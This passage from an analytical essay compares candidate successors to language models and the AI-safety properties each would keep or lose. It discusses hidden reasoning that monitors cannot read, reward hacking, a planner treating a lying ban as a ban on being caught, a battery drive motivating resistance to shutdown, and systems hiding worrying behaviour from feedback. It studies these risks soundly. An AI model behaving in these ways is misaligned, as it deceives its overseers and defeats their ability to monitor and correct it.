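| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | not given |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Emulate (former DeepMind researchers) | World models | up to $700 million, still in talks in September | $3–3.7 billion before the new money |
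| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | $1.45 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | not given |

This comes to about $4.2 billion if Emulate raises all it asked for. Investors are committing "trillions of dollars" to leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The alternatives' total is about 0.4 percent of just one trillion dollars. The comparison is rough because it sets completed funding rounds against commitments that may be spread over years. It also leaves out start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence and the large companies' own work on alternatives. Safe Superintelligence's founder, Ilya Sutskever, who was one of AlexNet's creators, thinks the "age of scaling" has given way to another age of research.

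A billion dollars is far more than it takes to keep research on a method going. Canada's programme did that for neural networks on a modest budget. A billion dollars is also enough for serious experiments, which Rosenblatt could not afford in the 1960s, but not for a training programme on the scale of the largest companies'.

The valuations are weak evidence of merit. 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, reports that Ineffable raised its money in two steps. Investors including Sequoia first put in $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, Sequoia and others put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, over 70 times as high. The company had no product at either point. One investor who declined recalled a half-hour talk without slides that left them with more questions than answers. Some later investors had missed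 investing early in OpenAI or Anthropic and did not want to miss the next such company.

Here, funding has come before results, as it did when ARPA supported symbolic AI. Fashion also affects funding. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. The investors may still be right, since Silver led the work on AlphaZero and LeCun backed convolutional networks for two decades before most of the field accepted them.

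### What protects language models

Modern AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so researchers have a strong reason to turn every problem into such multiplications. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers, write on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, that methods suited to the chips do well, companies then build more specialised chips for those methods, and other ideas are never properly tested. A rival method that needs a new kind of chip has a small market and must compete with methods that have a huge one, the same problem that ruined the Lisp machine makers.

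They also give the opposing argument that if everyone uses the same kind of chip, ideas compete on more equal terms and each improvement to the chips helps everybody. This is true only for methods that fit the chips.

Software adds to the difficulty, even between machines built for the same purpose. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested three popular machine-learning toolkits, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, on a graphics processor and on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. It took the 20 most-used functions from each toolkit, plus five random ones from each tenth of the usage ranking, and ran the toolkit's own tests for each function on both chips.

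| Toolkit | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Functions that did run were often much slower. On the TPU, 81.4 percent of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. Sorting a list of numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Even the 20 most popular PyTorch functions failed on the TPU slightly more often than the sample as a whole. JAX did well because its developers had designed it with TPUs in mind.

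The toolkits have changed since early 2023, and short tests of single functions may exaggerate the delay in a long training run. But both chips were made for neural networks. A method that needed something else would probably fare worse, and its inventors might blame the method for problems caused by the software.

This lock-in hurts some rivals more than others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processors in Google's data centres. World models are also neural networks and can use much of the same equipment. Chips based on brief electrical pulses, and programs that spend most of their time searching through symbols, benefit much less from it. Present hardware therefore favours a successor that does similar arithmetic to today's models, even if it learns something quite different.

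Benchmarks favour language models too. The best-known ones are written questions or programming tasks, so a system that predicts how a cup will move when a robot pushes it cannot take them. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis regards high scores on such tests as the optimisation of narrow tasks. He proposes giving an AI only what scientists knew before 1901 and seeing whether it can work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905. That would be a fairer test of originality, but only a finished system could pass it. Young methods need tests that can show progress while they are still weak. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's world models to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was far too weak to win an olympiad.

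World models could grow in another market first. Companies already use them to make images and train self-driving cars, and robot makers want them. Attention similarly developed in translation research before it spread to other areas.

### What could help a rival

Measured by loss, the returns from scaling are already small. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite OpenAI's 2020 finding that doubling compute lowers a language model's loss by only around 5 percent. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, halving a Transformer's distance above the minimum loss takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute. These curves don't show that progress is about to stop, because they have always been shallow and small drops in loss have brought large gains in ability. But each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last. A rival whose loss falls faster with compute becomes more attractive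 as compute budgets grow, as the Transformer did against the LSTM.

The data centres built for language models could also speed up a rival's growth. AlexNet's creators had two graphics processors, while a company that found a better method today could move thousands of chips to it within weeks. Collecting data could still cause delays. World models need video of ordinary actions, ideally filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which is much harder to collect than text. Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

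AI systems that do research could change the pace more than either. If they doubled the rate of shifts, the estimate of 36 percent from the five shifts since 1969 would rise to 58 percent. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to design chips and algorithms together, so that a new method would not have to wait for suitable hardware. They cite the k-d tree, a technique that sped up searches for similar items about as much as 40 years of better hardware. Such leaps are rare, though. In MIT data they also cite, 0.5 percent of algorithms whose computation grows with the square of the problem's size, as attention's does, improved each year to computation proportional to the size. Over five years that share is about 2.5 percent, although few of those algorithms can have received as much effort as attention does now.

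Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that a language model might invent a way for AI to keep learning after training, even if scaling alone did not provide one. He doubts this will happen soon because he thinks it will be hard for language models to go outside their own paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

Automated research works best when a program can score each idea quickly, as in reasoning training. Small changes to a language model are easy to score this way. A new paradigm may look worse in small experiments and need years of tuning, as neural networks did, so an automated search that keeps only the best scores would discard it. Automated research will also improve language models, and any rival will have to catch up with them. At first, then, it will probably speed up progress within the current paradigm.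 That could change if the systems become good enough to judge which ideas are worth pursuing despite poor early results, or cheap enough to run that they can pursue many such ideas at once.

### Will companies wait until scaling stalls?

Alexander argues that companies will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He expects them to then resume scaling with whichever works.

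Companies are already researching alternatives, so the claim can only be about switching to them. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 Transformer paper, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have projects on world models.

Past switches give Alexander's claim limited support. The LSTM was still improving with compute when the Transformer overtook it. OpenAI's work on reasoning reportedly began in 2023, well before GPT-4.5's disappointing release, and Moonshot adopted linear attention while full attention still worked. In each case developers could test the new method on a small scale or add it to a model they already had. The claim is more convincing for a method such as Silver's, which would make a company's stock of text and trained models largely useless. No leading developer has given up that much to switch methods, and none has much reason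 to as long as language models earn money and keep improving.

"A few months" looks optimistic for a method of that sort. MiniMax's first hybrid was a modest change to a familiar design, yet the company discovered its weakness only at a larger scale. A method that used the same text and chips might take over within a year, while one that needed new data, software and tests would probably take several years.

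A stall in language model progress would at least give people outside the companies some warning of a switch. They might get none if a company found a cheap replacement while language models were still improving, because that company would have the same commercial reasons to keep quiet as OpenAI had before o1.

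## How safe the candidate successors would be

Safety researchers rely on several properties of today's language models, and no candidate successor is likely to keep all of them. Some candidates would also have advantages that language models lack, such as goals that a person can read in the program's code. Six questions help to compare them:

- Does the system have to write out long reasoning in words, where a monitor can read it?
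- Does it learn its habits and values from human text?
- Do its weights stay fixed after release? If they keep changing, last month's test results may not describe this month's system.
- Do its goals come from examples and written instructions, or from a formula in code?
- Do present interpretability tools work on it?
- How much compute does it need? Governments can find and regulate a few huge data centres, but not a method that runs on a home computer.

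| System | Reasoning in words | Values from human text | Weights after release | Main source of goals | Present interpretability tools | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's language models | Mostly | Yes | Fixed | Text, ratings, checkable rewards | Work in part | Very large |
| Hidden-state reasoning | No | Yes | Fixed | The same | Mostly carry over | Very large |
| Diffusion language models | In part | Yes | Fixed | The same | Need adapting | Very large |
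| World models with planning | No | Little | Fixed or changing | Cost function in code | Simple ones carry over | Large |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | No | No | Changing | Reward function | Simple ones carry over | Probably very large |
| Brain-like designs | No | No | Changing | Reward function | Unknown | Disputed |
| Neurosymbolic systems | In part | In part | Mostly fixed | Rules and text | Symbolic part is readable | Varies |

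Few of these entries rest on experiments. Nobody has built a general-purpose system of the last four kinds, so the claims about the goals such systems would have are mostly conjecture.

### Language models that stop reasoning in words

A language model normally ends each step by choosing one token, which carries at most 16 bits of information if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta skipped this choice and fed the last layer's activation back in as the next input. In GPT-2, the small model they used, that activation is a list of 768 numbers, which can carry far more information.

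On a logic task that required planning ahead, the model was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent when it reasoned in words, and it needed fewer steps. On school mathematics it scored 34 percent, compared with 43 percent when it reasoned in words. The model was tiny, but these results show that the method can work.

Hidden reasoning would remove the readable text but change little else, because the model would still learn from human text and keep fixed weights. Researchers could study the hidden steps directly. Hao and colleagues turned some of them back into words and found that one step could represent several possible next moves. Anthropic's tools for describing activations are still unreliable, but they might decode the steps more thoroughly. Hidden reasoning is probably the easiest of these changes to introduce, because a company could keep its data, chips and trained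 models.

Diffusion language models still produce text, but they do not write the words in order. LLaDA (Nie et al., 2025) starts with a response made entirely of blanks. It guesses every missing word at once, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and repeats. A monitor could read each draft, but the model can fill in the end of the text before the middle. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li et al., 2025) found that the correct answer was often in place halfway through the process. Reasoning that appears after the answer cannot have produced it, so a monitor would need to check the order in which the words became final.

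### World models with built-in guardrails

LeCun's proposed successor uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video frame into a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details. Another network predicts the list for the next moment, without generating text or pictures. If the encoder gave every frame the same list, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training method has to prevent this.

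When the prediction also depends on an action, a planner can use it to compare actions before taking any. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the planner looks for the sequence of actions that gives the lowest value of

task cost(s_T) + guardrail cost(s₁) + … + guardrail cost(s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the predicted states. For a kitchen robot, the task cost might fall as the table gets clearer, and the guardrail cost might rise steeply whenever a knife comes near a person. The guardrail terms are immutable, so the system cannot learn to ignore them.

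LeCun calls such a system safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and his company, AMI Labs, promises plans "subject to safety guardrails". The argument has some force, because a language model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples, and users will always think of requests the examples did not cover. A guardrail in the planner applies to every plan, including plans for situations nobody foresaw.

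LeCun also argues that language models cannot be made reliable because their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 0.1 percent chance per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes.

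World models have a similar problem. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on planning error, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Real errors may be smaller, but searching for the best plan can make them matter more. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, explains that the search tends toward the model's mistakes in situations outside its training data. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, inputs that fool an image classifier.

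Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans that would injure somebody, and its world model correctly predicts the injury in 99 percent of them. The other ten plans look safe. If dangerous plans tend to be quicker, the search will probably choose one of those ten. The guardrail works as designed, but it acts on a false prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the subject, therefore recommends following each prediction through to the decision it affects instead of only measuring its accuracy.

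Researchers have several partial remedies:

- The planner can stay close to situations the model knows, for example by penalising plans on which several models disagree. *SAFER* notes that this gives up any improvement that lies further away.
- The system can explore to learn about unfamiliar situations, but for a car this means having accidents, at least in simulation.
- Another network can propose plans and leave the world model only to judge them, an approach that improved control in *CriticJEPA*.
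- A separate safety layer can estimate where unsafe areas are and how objects will move. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds one on top of a JEPA model, but points out that safety readings from a world model inherit its errors.

LeCun's design also lets the planner consider several possible futures and prepare for the worst of them, but this helps only if the model's predictions include the dangerous future.

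Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, raises the deeper objection that nobody knows what to write in the cost function of a general-purpose system (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). LeCun's 2022 paper suggested hard-wired drives such as avoiding an empty battery, seeking new experiences and feeling good when nearby people are happy. But a system that dislikes an empty battery, for example, has a reason to stop people from ever cutting off its electricity.

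Drives that would make a system kind are harder to specify. Byrnes imagines training a network to predict people's labels for whether anyone in a video frame looks happy or in pain. A capable planner scored by this network could do very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin. It might also make videos that fool the network. Making the cost function immutable stops the system from weakening it, but also preserves any mistake in it.

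*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies that changes to LeCun's design might solve these problems. LeCun treats safety as an engineering task, like making aircraft safe. He is probably right about narrow machines, since a rule like "stop if a person comes within one metre" is easy to write and test. AMI Labs is partly aiming at such uses, including factory control and robotics. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for a system that can invent technology or run a company, because nobody can list the harmful outcomes in advance.

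### Learning without human examples

The kind of system Silver wants to build would learn almost everything by trial and error. Its behaviour would depend on the reward function, the part of the program that gives it points. Such systems have a long record of reward hacking. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which a program controlled a boat in a racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove the boat in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

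Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks AI companies may have "dodged a bullet" by starting with human text. People's writing reflects their values, which average out to something fairly normal. Training on this writing gives a model habits that developers can adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. Marblestone warns that a design based more closely on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", because it would lack this starting point.

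This is plausible, but it compares a known system with one that nobody has built. Human text also contains plenty of deceit and cruelty, and language models trained on it have attacked real computer systems. The boat program shows that a simple reward can go badly wrong in a narrow task, but not what a more capable system with a better reward would do.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that the reward should combine measurements from the world with feedback from people, and that it should change when people show concern. Developers could then correct a bad goal gradually, before it did much damage. However, a capable system might learn to influence the feedback, for example by hiding whatever would worry people.

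Interpretability researchers could build on existing work. McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero represented many concepts that human chess players use, such as threats to the king. Other researchers later extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters. But Anthropic's tools rely on the model under study to write descriptions, so they would need substantial redesign to work on a model that had never learned a language.

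### Byrnes's case that a brain-like successor would be worse

Byrnes expects that language models will fall short of the most capable AI, and that a different method will reach it by using the brain's main learning tricks. Such a system would learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and judge plans by the reward it expects, but it would not be a copy of a brain.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes) argues that a language model picks up human habits along with human skills because it learns to produce what people would write in similar circumstances. A brain-like system would observe people without copying them. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not acquire a wish to queue, or to be polite about it, because its wishes would come from its reward function.

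Byrnes uses made-up numbers to show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might write a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning from text raises this to 0.1 percent, training on ratings to 1 percent, and reasoning training to 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, learning from text accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten of improvement, or 95 percent. That share depends on the choice of scale, though. The later stages still make success 300 times as likely, and a model could learn bad habits in them. Byrnes agrees that reasoning training makes language models more prone to lie and cheat.

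*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI planner searching powerfully for ways to satisfy a goal will find ways its programmers did not intend. For example, it will treat a rule against lying as a rule against being caught. People mostly avoid such ruthlessness because evolution gave them social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent in code. Byrnes is trying to work out how these instincts operate in the brain so that programmers could reproduce them.

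Byrnes applies the same reasoning to language models. Either they keep imitating people and never go far beyond human knowledge, or developers make them much better at pursuing outcomes, in which case the ruthlessness returns. A commenter on the essay objected that people invent things by pursuing outcomes and are usually not ruthless about it, so a model that learned to imitate the whole process of invention might inherit their restraint. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate what a person knows after a month of study, but cannot imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. The central disagreement is how much of that process imitation can capture, and experiments could help to settle it.

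Byrnes also expects the new method to arrive abruptly. He guesses that training a system as capable as a person would take one gaming graphics card, and that researchers would need at most 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to a system far beyond human ability, which might take less than two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to build such a system, so rules that depend on monitoring data centres would fail. His main evidence is that the brain is compact and learns efficiently, but nobody knows how well its methods would run on a chip.

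Critics reply that weaker versions would come first. A company could run an inefficient but useful version in a huge data centre before anyone found the most efficient one. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, as they have combined attention with recurrent memory, which would make the change more gradual. One critic estimates from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, that going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes answers that a copy of the brain's method may do nothing impressive until it is complete, and that adding imitation might hinder it.

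LeCun told Manyika it "just can't possibly happen" that a small team working in secret will solve the problem. Past shifts support both him and the critics. Neural networks were reading cheques more than a decade before AlexNet, and the Transformer was translating text five years before ChatGPT, but most researchers did not see what those early versions would lead to. A brain-like method could also give years of warning that few people recognise, leaving safety researchers little better prepared than if it had arrived suddenly.

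### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, wants to avoid giving an advanced system goals of its own. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but not act. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence and estimate how likely each is. Another would answer questions using all of those theories, weighted by likelihood. The system would treat a human statement as evidence to explain, so it could distinguish "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe".

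Suppose the system thinks a bridge is sound with probability 0.7 and cracked with probability 0.3, and that a heavy lorry would bring it down with probability 0.001 if sound and 0.2 if cracked. The overall risk is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.061, or about 6 percent.

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1 percent and let the lorry cross. Bengio suggests supervising other AI systems by estimating the risk of their actions and blocking any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

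Fortune (2026) reports that his recent research has raised his optimism about AI safety "by a big margin". The main objection is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to do so. The calculation is also much harder in practice, because nobody can list every theory. A neural network would have to approximate the answer, and it might be confidently wrong about the unusual situations that matter most.

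Scientist AI therefore looks more promising as a check on agents than as a replacement for them. In that role it would have to detect dangers in plans made by systems that might be more capable than it.

### Symbols and proofs

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, in the hope of regaining some of the transparency of expert systems. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. People could check each step of the proof.

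Symbolic rules are harder to rely on in the physical world than in geometry, where problems are stated exactly. If a car's neural network mistakes a child for a plastic bag, logically sound rules will still allow the car to drive on. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating spacecraft and reactor operations, tries to limit this danger. It uses a JEPA model as one component, checks plans with symbolic rules and adds a gate that stops the system from proceeding when a situation looks unlike the training data. This is sensible when a machine can safely wait, which a car moving at full speed cannot do.

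*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious plan with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions will meet that definition in the model, or at least puts a limit on the chance that they won't. Engineers already do this for small systems, for instance by proving that a traffic light controller will never show green in two crossing directions.

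Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, because it covers every case in the model, though not what the model leaves out, such as a driver who ignores a red light. The main objection is that for a general-purpose AI, the model would have to include human behaviour, and the safety statement would have to define harm. Byrnes raises the same difficulties about LeCun's cost function. Better automated provers would make the proofs easier to produce without solving either problem. Guarantees therefore seem realistic for chips, software and some machines, but remote for an AI adviser that talks to millions of people.

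### A worked forecast

Past shifts suggest a chance of about 30 percent that a change as large as the Transformer happens within five years, though 15 or 60 percent would also fit the record. The chance that such a change removes a given safety property is

chance of a shift × chance that the shift removes the property.

The second factor depends on which candidate wins. Every number in the next table is an assumption, based loosely on how easily companies could adopt each method and on the mechanisms above.

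| Candidate | Share of possible shifts | Loses readable reasoning | Loses values from human text | Weights change during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state reasoning | 30% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Diffusion language models | 15% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| World models | 20% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 10% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Brain-like designs | 5% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
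| Neurosymbolic systems | 5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Something else | 15% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 71% | 35% | 32% |

The first three columns of results below are the averages multiplied by the chance of a shift. The last column keeps the chance of a shift at 30 percent but assumes that more radical methods are more likely to win. World models get 35 percent of the shifts, reinforcement learning without human data gets 20 percent, and neurosymbolic systems get 5 percent. Brain-like designs, hidden-state reasoning, diffusion and "something else" get 10 percent each.

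| Change within five years | Shift 15% likely | Shift 30% likely | Shift 60% likely | Shift 30% likely, radical methods favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning lost | 11% | 21% | 43% | 22% |
| Values from human text lost | 5% | 11% | 21% | 17% |
| Weights change during use | 5% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

The estimate for readable reasoning hardly depends on which candidate wins, because most candidates would make reasoning unreadable, but the winner matters much more to the estimate for values learned from human text. Hidden-state reasoning and diffusion, which together make up 45 percent of the assumed shifts, would change language models without replacing them. On the original assumptions, the chance of a true successor within five years is therefore at most 55 percent of the 30 percent chance of any shift, or about 17 percent.

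These figures leave out changes that could happen without a paradigm shift. Existing models are already getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. If we again assume a probability, this time a 20 percent chance that this trend makes their reasoning useless for monitoring within five years, it adds 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points, and raises the total chance of losing readable reasoning from 21 to 35 percent.

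Hidden-state reasoning contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 8 of the 21 percentage points of risk that come from a shift. The leading developers could remove most of those 8 points if they all agreed not to use it and kept to the agreement, but this would not reduce the risk from the other candidates.
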